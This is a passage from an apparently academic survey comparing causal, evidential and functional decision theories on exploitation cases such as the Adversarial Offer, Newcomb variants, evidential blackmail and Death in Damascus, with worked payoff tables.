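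Arntzenius would have him make a mixed decision, which assigns a probability to each option, here 50% to each box. The idea is that he won't regret it, because both boxes look equally good and the mixture seems worth the same as either. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that this is the wrong value for the mixture.

Plommer illustrates the mistake with two pets, Tom and Tim, who are brothers and equally likely to be cats or dogs. An even $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But if you must bet "dog" when Tom is a cat and "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose $100, even though averaging two fair bets seems to give another fair bet. You lose because the brothers' species determines both which bet you make and who wins it.

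A mixed decision has the same flaw if the predictor can foresee which option it will lead to. In one of Plommer's cases, a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw the contestant wouldn't open, and opening box A always earns a $10 bonus. Deliberation ends with a 55% chance of opening A, when each box looks worth $55. If the host is never wrong, the contestant never gets the $100, so the mixture is worth only $5.50, from a 55% chance of the bonus. A contestant who has settled on the mixture would therefore rather open either box for certain. Mixed decisions do work against a host who can foresee only the probabilities, because he can't tell which box the contestant will end up opening.

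The seller in the Adversarial Offer predicts the buyer's final choice, even if the buyer randomizes. If the predictions are 75% accurate, a buyer who randomizes between the boxes loses 25 cents on average, although buying either box looks like it would gain at least 50 cents on average. Randomizing is no more ratifiable than the other options.

Joyce gives a different reason for letting beliefs settle. A buyer has inconsistent beliefs if he thinks he always does what CDT ranks best but also thinks he might do something it ranks lower. Removing the inconsistency leaves him undecided between the boxes, and he may take either. Plommer tentatively accepts this account, except for Joyce's view that mixed decisions are equally acceptable. The account explains how a CDT buyer can have coherent beliefs, but he still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. He can foresee this loss on Monday, so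 he pays the 20 cents.

### Which causal theories still buy a box

Causalists now disagree so much about unstable and multiply stable choices that Weatherson treats CDT as a family of theories. All of them take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They come apart when an agent has two options and each looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it, as in this example with an almost perfect predictor:

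| | Forecast: Up | Forecast: Down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | 34 | 40 |
| Choose Down | 22 | 44 |

Weatherson finds four verdicts among causalists:

- Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare the results of correct forecasts, as EDT does, and choose Down because 44 is more than 34.
- Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett add up each row and choose Up because 74 is more than 66.
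- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either.
- Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely the agent thought each choice was at the start of deliberation.

This doesn't settle what they would do in the Adversarial Offer, where no option is stable. An agent who follows orthodox CDT buys a box, as the original proof shows. Agents who follow Arntzenius's or Joyce's version also buy one, because deliberation leaves them choosing between the boxes.

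The second group's comparison also favours buying. If the seller predicts almost perfectly, buying B1 loses $1 when she forecast that choice and gains $2 when she forecast a refusal, for a total gain of $1. Refusing pays $0 in both cases. These theories extend the comparison to three options in different ways, but buying either box beats refusing when only those two options are compared.

The third group is harder to classify. Fusco's test permits only stable choices, and none of the buyer's three options is stable, so it rules out all of them. Spencer thinks rationality requires taking the safe envelope in the Frustrater, and by the same reasoning the buyer should refuse. A causalist can therefore avoid the loss without giving up causal decision theory, but most versions of the theory don't prevent it.

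### Risk aversion

A buyer who squares probabilities, as in Solomon's risk-averse CDT, values paying $1 for a box that holds $3 with probability p at −1 + 3p² dollars. At p = 0.5 this is −$0.25, so he refuses to buy. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 to every outcome.

But the buyer needs to be only 58% confident that a box is full to buy it. Once he is sure he will refuse, he thinks each box has about an 87.5% chance of being full and values it at $1.30. Refusing would be stable only if he raised probabilities to at least the ninth power instead of squaring them.

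Combining risk aversion with deliberation works well in the Frustrater. With a 90% accurate predictor, Solomon's agent ends up about 85% confident that it will take the envelope. The same calculation gives a much worse result for the Adversarial Offer. If the seller's mistakes are evenly split, the buyer ends up only about 5% confident that he will refuse. This is because the seller fills both boxes when predicting a refusal, so even a slight inclination to refuse makes them attractive.

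If those credences also match how often he refuses, he buys about 95% of the time and loses nearly 24 cents on average. On Monday, his risk aversion makes the offer look even worse than it is, so he would pay up to 80 cents to cancel it.

### Imprecise credences

The proof that CDT buys a box assumes that the buyer has one exact credence for each forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he may instead have a set of probability distributions, without favoring any of them. B1 is probably empty under one distribution, and B2 is probably empty under another. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, each box might be worth −$0.25, while refusing is worth $0. So he refuses, and he has no reason to pay on Monday.

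A causal decision theorist who judges each option by its worst case across probability distributions still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is $1,000 better on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this worst-case rule among the substantial changes that could save CDT.

The change conflicts with the principle that a rational agent should accept at least one of two complementary bets, which win in opposite circumstances. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. One $1 ticket pays $3 if the next ball is red, and another pays $3 if it is black. One of the tickets must be worth at least 50 cents more than its price, but an agent who adopts the change may refuse both, even though no predictor is involved. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that agents with imprecise credences needn't follow the principle.

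A more serious problem is that the buyer's refusal is still unstable. If he trusts the seller's stated accuracy, then once he is sure he will refuse, he should be 75% confident that she predicted it. Every distribution in his set should then make each box at least 75% likely to be full, so even its worst-case value is $1.25. The defence works only if he stays unsure of what he will do, or doesn't use what he knows about his own choice to judge whether the boxes are full.

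### Choosing a whole policy

The buyer in the Opt-Out pays on Monday because he expects to choose badly on Tuesday. Policy-based CDT avoids this by having him evaluate complete plans in advance and then carry out the best one. His four plans are to pay the 20 cents, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Whatever the seller predicted, refusing everything is better than paying the 20 cents, so he never chooses that plan.

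That stops the certain loss, but he still plans to buy a box. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday at least one plan to buy a box still rates higher than refusing under CDT. Following that plan loses him 25 cents on average, 5 cents more than paying to cancel. The change makes no difference in the one-step Adversarial Offer, where there is nothing to plan.

It is also unclear when the plan should start. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. If the agent follows the plan that CDT would have favoured on Thursday, it takes one box, because a commitment to one-boxing on Thursday could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision comes on Saturday, and it takes both boxes. A trivial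 choice about a sweet shouldn't determine how many boxes the agent takes. A further problem is that it is unclear what the plan should cover if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision.

A causalist might prefer to leave CDT alone and blame the certain loss on the buyer's inability to commit himself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a general form of this reply, the Binding Principle, which Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had suggested. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves to a future course of action.

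In the motivating case, Satan offers Eve infinitely many ever smaller pieces of an apple. Each piece is worth having, and she loses 10 units only if she takes infinitely many. Whether she follows CDT or EDT, she accepts every piece and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. She would avoid this loss if she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces.

Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it to the older idea that a theory's failures are excused when they arise only for agents who can't randomise. Even if the principle were right, it would excuse only the loss of the 20 cents, because a buyer who could bind himself on Monday would bind himself to buy a box.

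### When the buyer may be the seller's simulation

Neal's argument about simulated participants defends CDT without changing it. In Newcomb's problem, a participant who can't tell whether they are real or the predictor's simulation should be 50% confident of each.

CDT recommends one-boxing if the participant would want the real person to get as much money as possible even after finding out that they are the simulation. Taking one box instead of two loses $1,000 if they are real and gains $1,000,000 if they are simulated. With a probability of 0.5 for each, the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, whatever the other copy does. A participant who wouldn't care about the real person's money would still take both boxes, but Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent.

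Neal doesn't apply this calculation to the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller simulates the buyer perfectly and fills each box that the simulation doesn't buy. The buyer gives himself an even chance of being the simulation and cares only about the real buyer's money. His causal expectations then depend on what he thinks the other copy does:

| The other copy | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of refusing |
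|---|---|---|---|
| buys B1 | −$1 | $2 | $1 |
| buys B2 | $2 | −$1 | $1 |
| refuses | $1 | $1 | $0 |

A buyer who thinks he may be the simulation has a causal reason to refuse, because if he is, refusing makes the seller fill both boxes. If he thinks the other copy is equally likely to buy B1 or B2, his expected gain is 50 cents from buying either box and $1 from refusing, so refusing is the right choice under CDT, which it never is in the original offer.

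The argument still doesn't fully carry over. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better whatever the other copy does, so knowing that the copies will choose alike changes nothing. Here, a buyer who is sure that both copies will refuse would rather buy a box, and one who is sure that both will buy B1 would rather buy B2, so every option is as unstable as before. If the copies could randomise independently, they could settle on choosing each option with probability one-third, for an average gain of about 67 cents. Copies that can't randomise may still buy the same empty box.

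### How the defences compare

The table assumes the original offer, with a 75% accurate seller and a $3 prize, except that the simulation row assumes a perfect simulation.

| Defence | Avoids the expected loss? | Avoids the certain loss? | Keeps two-boxing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing an unpredictable coin | Only if the boxes are tied and the seller doesn't punish tossing | Only if he expects to toss on Tuesday | Yes |
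| Taking only ratifiable options | Gives no advice | Unclear | Yes |
| Ratifiable options first, then the highest conditional expectation | Yes | Yes | Yes in the standard problem, but not in every variant |
| Deliberating until beliefs settle | No | No | Yes |
| Adding up rows, as Gallow's group does | No | No | Yes |
| Risk aversion, squaring probabilities | Only if he doesn't expect to refuse | Only if he expects to refuse on Tuesday | Yes |
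| Imprecise credences, judged by the worst case | Only if he stays unsure of refusing | Only if he expects to refuse on Tuesday | Yes |
| Choosing a whole policy | No | Yes | Depends on when the plan starts |
| Possibly being the simulation | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |

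## Applying the same tests to evidential decision theory

An EDT agent refuses the Adversarial Offer and has no reason to pay to cancel it. But it is certain to lose money on Conitzer's bets about the colour of Sleeping Beauty's room, and critics of EDT have looked for other ways to exploit it. An EDT agent takes into account every correlation between its choice and the world, so an opponent might profit by creating one that the agent would do better to ignore.

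### Yankees v. Red Sox

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) imagines Mary betting on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games, and Mary must make one of two bets on each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| Back the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 |

Backing the Yankees gains 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, and backing the Red Sox loses 70 cents. But just before each bet, someone who perfectly predicts both the games and Mary's choices announces whether she will win or lose it. Under EDT, her options are then worth:

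| | After hearing "you will win" | After hearing "you will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Back the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

Mary backs the Red Sox whatever she hears. The Yankees still win 90% of the games, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game.

In Arntzenius's example, a CDT agent ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees every time and gains 70 cents a game. This result holds only if the agent has no beliefs about which bet it will make. Wells considers a CDT agent that has such beliefs and hears that it will lose. The Yankees will then win only if the agent backs the Red Sox. CDT favours backing the Yankees only if the agent is more than two-thirds confident that they will win, which here means being more than two-thirds confident that it will back the Red Sox. Once it expects to back the Yankees, the Red Sox look better. The choice is unstable, as in Damascus,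 so the agent can't count on gaining 70 cents a game.

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) raise two objections. One is that the story is subtly incoherent, for reasons they take from Michael Dummett's work on believing that one can affect the past. Trouble could arise if Mary decided to back the Yankees on hearing "win" and the Red Sox on hearing "lose". Whenever the Red Sox were going to win the game, either announcement would then be false.

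Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Those who back the Red Sox do a dollar better than other bettors, both among people who have heard that they will win and among people who have heard that they will lose. Mary always knows which group she is in. Ahmed makes the same point elsewhere with the example of a medical check-up. Most people who go for one are ill that week and most people who don't are well, but someone with dizzy spells should still go.

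Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. An option can do better in each of two groups and still do worse overall, because the people who choose it are mostly in the group with worse outcomes. People who bet on the Red Sox are told 90% of the time that they will lose, while people who bet on the Yankees are told this only 10% of the time.

Schwarz accepts that Mary's loss isn't foreseeable in Ahmed's sense, which depends only on what she should expect from each bet given her evidence when she chooses. But this is EDT's own standard, so someone arguing for EDT can't assume it.

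In any case, Mary isn't free to walk away. If she could sit out a game, she would do so whenever she heard that she would lose, and would never lose anything. The more awkward result for EDT is that she would rather not hear the announcements. Wells points out that she would pay a fee before the series to silence the predictor, since she would then back the Yankees and expect to gain 70 cents a game instead of losing 70. (A CDT agent that foresees its own indecision would pay too.)

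### Newcomb's problem with a transparent box

The same reluctance to learn appears in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Because the agent can see whether the million is there, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes under either EDT or CDT. A good predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so the agent finds only $1,000. Arntzenius considers people insane if they would leave the $1,000 behind even with the million in view, but such people usually find the million and end up rich.

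EDT and CDT disagree when looking is optional. In a version that Wells calls Viewcomb, the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. With a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent will pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is the difference between the expected values it usually assigns to taking one box and taking both. It pays because it currently prefers to take one box but knows that if it looked, it would take both, whatever it saw.

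Arntzenius thinks this breaks a requirement of rationality he calls Weak Desire Reflection. If an agent will only gain evidence between now and later, the value it now assigns to an option should equal the average of the values it expects to assign later. He compares the agent's later self to a friend who has the same values and initial beliefs but has since learned more, and whose advice it would be sensible to take.

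The inconsistency comes from how EDT weighs possible evidence. Let I be what the agent might learn, and let V(A, I) be the conditional expectation of option A after the agent learns I.

- value of A now: Σ P(I | A) × V(A, I)
- average later value of A: Σ P(I) × V(A, I)

The two sums can differ if the evidence correlates with the choice. Suppose the agent is sure that it will look and take both boxes. It then has a 10% chance of seeing the million, so the average later value of taking one box is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. The current value of taking one box is $900,000, because the million would probably be there if the agent did so. Demski's argument that EDT ranks options consistently over time doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent is equally likely to reach the later choice whatever it will do there.

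Arntzenius shows that CDT meets his requirement if the agent describes the facts outside its control in enough detail. This result is consistent with the Opt-Out, in which a CDT buyer pays on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday, because the requirement covers only changes of mind caused by new evidence, and the buyer changes his mind without learning anything.

Viewcomb isn't a good example of exploitation. The EDT agent pays voluntarily, and a causalist can say that looking and then taking both boxes would have left it richer by the fee plus $1,000, whatever the box held. But an EDT agent that pays a small fee still ends up far richer on average than a CDT agent, because its box usually contains the million. Causalists who blame unequal opportunities for CDT agents' lower winnings in Newcomb's problem can't ignore unequal opportunities here. Wells doesn't base his case against EDT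 on this problem.

### Paying for a free box

Wells's main case gives every agent the same opportunities. It starts from the coin toss in which a box contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying brings no benefit. Wells adds a predictor who forecasts whether the agent will pay and then sets a light.

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays |
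|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | light on | second coin decides |
| Bill in the box | second coin decides | light off |

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that the agent sees the light before choosing. If the light is on and the agent pays, the box must contain the cheque, because a bill would have meant that the light was off. The other conditional expectations follow in the same way:

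| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Take it for free | 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667 | −$4,000 |
| Pay $3,000 | $3,000 | 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667 |

An EDT agent pays in both cases and loses an average of $2,000, while a CDT agent takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. This is Simpson's paradox again, because the light is on only a quarter of the time for agents who pay, but three-quarters of the time for those who don't.

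In the full version, which Wells calls Newcomb Coin Toss, the agent can pay $2,000 to choose without seeing the light. Until an EDT agent sees the light, its choice gives it no evidence about the cheque, so it considers paying for the box a waste of $3,000. It expects to lose an average of $2,000 if it looks, but only $1,000 if it pays the fee and then takes the box for free, so it pays the fee. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

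Wells shows that the case still works if the predictor is 99% accurate. With these sums, the predictor has to be at least about 97% accurate, but 80% would be enough if the box cost $1,000 and the fee were smaller.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any one problem in which EDT agents do worse. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's objection is that the comparison is unfair because the agents have different evidence at the first stage. The EDT agent knows that it would pay for the box after seeing the light, and the CDT agent knows that it wouldn't. Weatherson replies that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence, since the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.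 If that makes a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't argue against two-boxing on the grounds that two-boxers end up poorer.

Ahmed's objection would also help CDT in the Opt-Out, because a buyer pays on Monday only if he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. The objection doesn't apply if the agent has to see the light, because the agent then makes only one choice. An EDT agent would then pay $3,000 for a box it could have had for free. It has to accept the box, which may contain a bill, but the $3,000 payment is optional. An evidentialist can still say, as Ahmed and Price do about Mary, that among agents who have seen the same light, those who pay do better. But overall, payers and non-payers are equally likely to have the cheque, so it is hard to see what an agent gains by paying the $3,000.

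### A game in which EDT earns less

Weatherson gives his own case, in which the agents have the same evidence when their choices differ. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A predictor, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the predictor forecast almost perfectly what the player would say after heads and after tails. The table shows the player's winnings in units of utility.

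| Coin | Player says | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an EDT player reasons as follows:

1. If the player says "Up", the predictor probably expected "Up" after both heads and tails. The word then gives the predictor no information, so the guess is random and the player averages (40 + 28)/2 = 34.
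2. If the player says "Down", the predictor probably expected this, correctly guesses tails, and the player gets 44.

The EDT player therefore says "Down" after tails. This always reveals how the coin landed, so the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

In Gallow's version of CDT, a word's value also depends on what it would earn if the forecast were wrong, which favours "Up", as in the earlier comparison of causal theories. A player who follows it always says "Up", so the predictor always guesses at random. The player earns an average of (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

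Both players have the same evidence after tails, and saying "Down" usually earns the EDT player more at that point. But the EDT player does worse after heads, because the predictor can rule out tails, when this player would have said "Down". An EDT player who could make a binding plan before the coin toss would plan to say "Up" however the coin lands.

If x replaces the prize of 400, the average under Gallow's theory is (108 + x)/4. This is less than the EDT player's average of 42 when x is below 60. But the two players disagree only about what to say after tails, and x is a prize for what happens after heads. Which player wins more therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the disputed choice under both theories. Because such comparisons sometimes favour one theory and sometimes the other, Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use winnings as an argument against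 CDT, but he doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong.

The game doesn't favour causal theories in general, since Arntzenius's version of CDT also chooses "Down" after tails and averages 42. Nobody exploits the EDT player, who pays nothing and always wins something. Gallow suggests that the sign of rational choice is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it ends up with.

### Evidential blackmail

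An opponent can also take money from an EDT agent directly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay in response to a certain message. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, and sends the message only if exactly one of these statements is true:

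- There will be a scandal.
- The agent will pay.

The sender explains this rule in the message and asks for $100 million, but doesn't reveal which statement is true. The case is also known as XOR Blackmail, after the logical term "exclusive or".

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, which is no less likely for agents that pay. A CDT agent refuses, because paying would leave it $100 million poorer whether or not there is a scandal.

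| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | gets the message and pays $100 million | gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | gets no message and loses nothing | gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The researcher can profit only from an agent that would pay, so nobody has a financial reason to try the scheme on an agent that would refuse. An agent that would refuse gets the message only when the scandal is real.

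Soares and Fallenstein present this as a case in which the tickle defence fails. The message connects the scandal with the agent's final choice, so however well the agent knows its own desires, it can still infer that refusing would mean there was a scandal.

A researcher whose forecasts are less accurate has to demand less money. Suppose the forecasts are wrong equally often for agents that pay and agents that refuse, and that the errors are independent of whether there is a scandal. An EDT agent will then pay up to $150 million multiplied by how much more probable it considers a scandal if it refuses than if it pays.

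| Accuracy | Credence in a scandal if it pays | Credence in a scandal if it refuses | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.33% | 0.49% | about $240,000 |
| 90% | 0.04% | 3.5% | about $5 million |
| 99% | 0.004% | 28% | about $43 million |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $150 million |

Getting the agent to pay $100 million requires an accuracy of about 99.8%, because a scandal is so unlikely to begin with. But any accuracy above 50% gives the agent a reason to pay something, just as it lets the seller in the Adversarial Offer make a profit.

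The agent knows the rules and could refuse at no cost, as a fair test requires. A blackmailer could also profit without the researcher's private information about the scandal, which might otherwise seem to disqualify the case. If an outside party sent the messages and passed on any payment, a blackmailer who knew no more than the agent would still collect an average of $99.6 million with perfect predictions.

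The loss is therefore an expected loss, though a very likely one. An evidentialist can correctly point out that, among agents who get the message, those who pay lose less than those who refuse, but this is only because agents who refuse don't get the message when there is no scandal. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would spend up to $99.6 million to make itself unable to pay.

### Paying to make bad news less informative

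David Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", and used Newcomb's problem as his example. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept the objection but reject the example, because some theories that don't recommend managing the news also recommend taking one box. They offer a case in which the agent does nothing but manage the news.

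Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free their prisoner, John, if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before they do either, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory after the first round. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

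If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If he pays, he should allow for the possibility that this is the second round and that he has already rigged the light:

1. After tails, the first light is red with probability 0.9. The second is red with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average is 0.945.
2. After heads, the first light is red with probability 0.1. The second is red with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The average is 0.145.
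3. His credence that the coin landed tails is therefore 0.945/(0.945 + 0.145), or about 86.7%.

Paying makes the red light weaker evidence of torture, so an EDT agent who cares far more about torture than about a dollar will pay. A CDT agent keeps the dollar because paying can't change how the coin landed.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns customers the day before they have a migraine. For an extra charge, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. An EDT agent wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, since they don't prevent migraines. But after getting a warning, it would be glad to learn that it had bought them. John pays now because paying is evidence that he may have paid before.

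This reasoning would fail on some views about Sleeping Beauty. On those views, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, so paying doesn't change his credence in torture. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, with a second coin deciding the order. John then never has the same experience twice, and the figures are 90% and 86.7% on all the main views.

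In Viewcomb, an EDT agent pays to stop itself from making a later choice that it currently disapproves of. John can't justify paying in this way, because nothing he does later depends on what he sees. He also can't say that paying gave him better opportunities, since the kidnappers torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't.

The case meets the conditions of a fair test better than blackmail does. John can refuse for free, and nobody has to predict his choice or hide anything useful from him. Once he has seen a red light, his loss is certain, and he gets nothing for it however the coin landed. The case relies on memory loss, as Conitzer's Dutch book does, but Isaacs and Levinstein note that twins who are sure to choose alike could replace John's two rounds.

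An evidentialist could allow only ratifiable options. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would probably stop John from paying, but they distrust the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. John could also avoid the loss by choosing a policy before the first light. At that point his chance of torture is 50% whether or not he plans to pay, so even under EDT he would plan to keep his money.

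## Applying the same tests to logical decision theories

An EDT agent pays the blackmailer because it gives weight to every correlation between its choice and the world, while a CDT agent buys a box because it ignores all correlations that aren't due to its choice's effects. Functional decision theory (FDT), the best-known logical decision theory, is designed to count only the correlations that should matter.

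### Changing the procedure instead of the act

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. Imagining a different answer to the sum means imagining both displays changing. But if both calculators are pink, we can imagine the first being green without changing the second. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor's model of an agent is like a second calculator working on the same sum, while a gene that causes both smoking and cancer is more like the shared colour.

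A causal diagram of Newcomb's problem shows how logical decision theories differ from CDT. The output of the agent's decision procedure is at the top, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the predictor's forecast. A third arrow runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the act determine the payoff.

- A CDT agent cuts the arrow leading into the act, sets the act by hand and follows the arrows forward from there. The forecast stays as it was.
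- An FDT agent sets the output at the top and follows both arrows, so the act and the forecast change together.
- An EDT agent cuts nothing. It supposes that it has learned its act and revises its beliefs about everything connected to it.

If do(X = x) means setting X to x and changing only what depends on X, and U is the payoff, the three values of an option a are:

- CDT: E(U | do(act = a))
- EDT: E(U | act = a)
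- FDT: E(U | do(output = a))

With a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as an EDT agent does. But it smokes if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, as a CDT agent does, because the gene doesn't depend on its decision procedure.

### Choosing a policy

A policy assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, selects the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything, and the agent then does what that policy assigns to its actual observation. FDT works in much the same way. After an observation, the agent asks what its procedure should return in response, without assuming that it would have made the same observation regardless of what the procedure returns.

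This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor puts the million in the second box if she forecasts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. The two policies are worth:

- take one box if it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes if it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, while CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. An EDT agent would pay to avoid looking, but an FDT agent has no reason to, because seeing the contents doesn't change what it does.

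### Verdicts in four cases

The table shows what each option is worth under each rule. In the two blackmail cases, the agent has already received the threat or message. L is the loss that a CDT agent already expects from the scandal.

| Case | Option | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | Buy the better box | at least $0.50 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus, with a $1 cost for fleeing | Stay | $499.50 | $0 | $0 |
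| | Flee | $499.50 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Evidential blackmail, in millions | Pay | −$100 − L | −$100 | −$100.2 |
| | Refuse | −L | −$150 | −$0.6 |
| Blackmail by a perfect predictor of payment | Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| | Refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

In the Adversarial Offer, suppose the seller forecasts by modelling the buyer's procedure. If the procedure returned "B1", her model would also have returned "B1" with probability 0.75. The box would then probably be empty, so FDT values buying it at −$0.25, as EDT does. The same goes for B2, so the buyer refuses. He also has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. His refusal is stable, unlike a CDT buyer's, because although he knows that both boxes are probably full, he reasons that if he bought one, the seller would probably have left it empty.

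The Damascus figures come from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), where survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. A CDT agent who is 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. As it deliberates, it settles on a 50.05% chance of staying, where the two options look equally good. If it acts on those odds, it flees almost half the time, paying the dollar and dying anyway. An FDT agent supposes that Death's appointment book would match whatever it decided, so it stays and saves the dollar.

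Soares and Levinstein also add a third destination, Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 and surviving is worth −$1. Wherever Death is waiting, going to either city is better than climbing the mountain, so no standard version of CDT permits the climb. But Death always waits wherever the agent goes. A CDT agent therefore ends up with nothing in one of the cities, while an FDT agent climbs and gets $500.

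EDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in all of these cases, but not in evidential blackmail. Whether the message arrives depends on how the agent's procedure would respond to it, but the chance of a scandal doesn't. An FDT agent therefore compares the average losses of payers and refusers, and it refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, but because it supposes that if it paid, it would still have received the message and the scandal would be just as likely, even if that means a perfect predictor made a mistake.

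In the last case in the table, both CDT and EDT agents pay. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program, which she can't then stop, that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because it reasons that if its decision procedure returned "refuse", the blackmailer wouldn't have started the program.

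The FDT agent's answer depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. If she does so 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so the agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If she does so 0.11% of the time, the policy costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays.

A blackmailer could exploit this by announcing that she will start the program against 0.2% of the people she expects to refuse. Refusing would then cost an average of $2,000, so an FDT agent would pay $1,000 every time. It would refuse only if it thought she had made the announcement because she expected its procedure to pay. The formula doesn't determine whether that is the case, because it takes such dependencies as given.

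### Acts that are worse for the agent

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that functional decision theory (FDT) gives "insane recommendations". Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will ever happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but sometimes makes mistakes. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay as long as the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz considers it irrelevant that refusers are rarely blackmailed, because this person is already being blackmailed.

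*Defending Functional Decision Theory* discusses a more extreme case by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she forecast that the agent would take the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she forecast "right", so the bomb is in the left box. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. The post defends this choice because an agent with this policy saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases.

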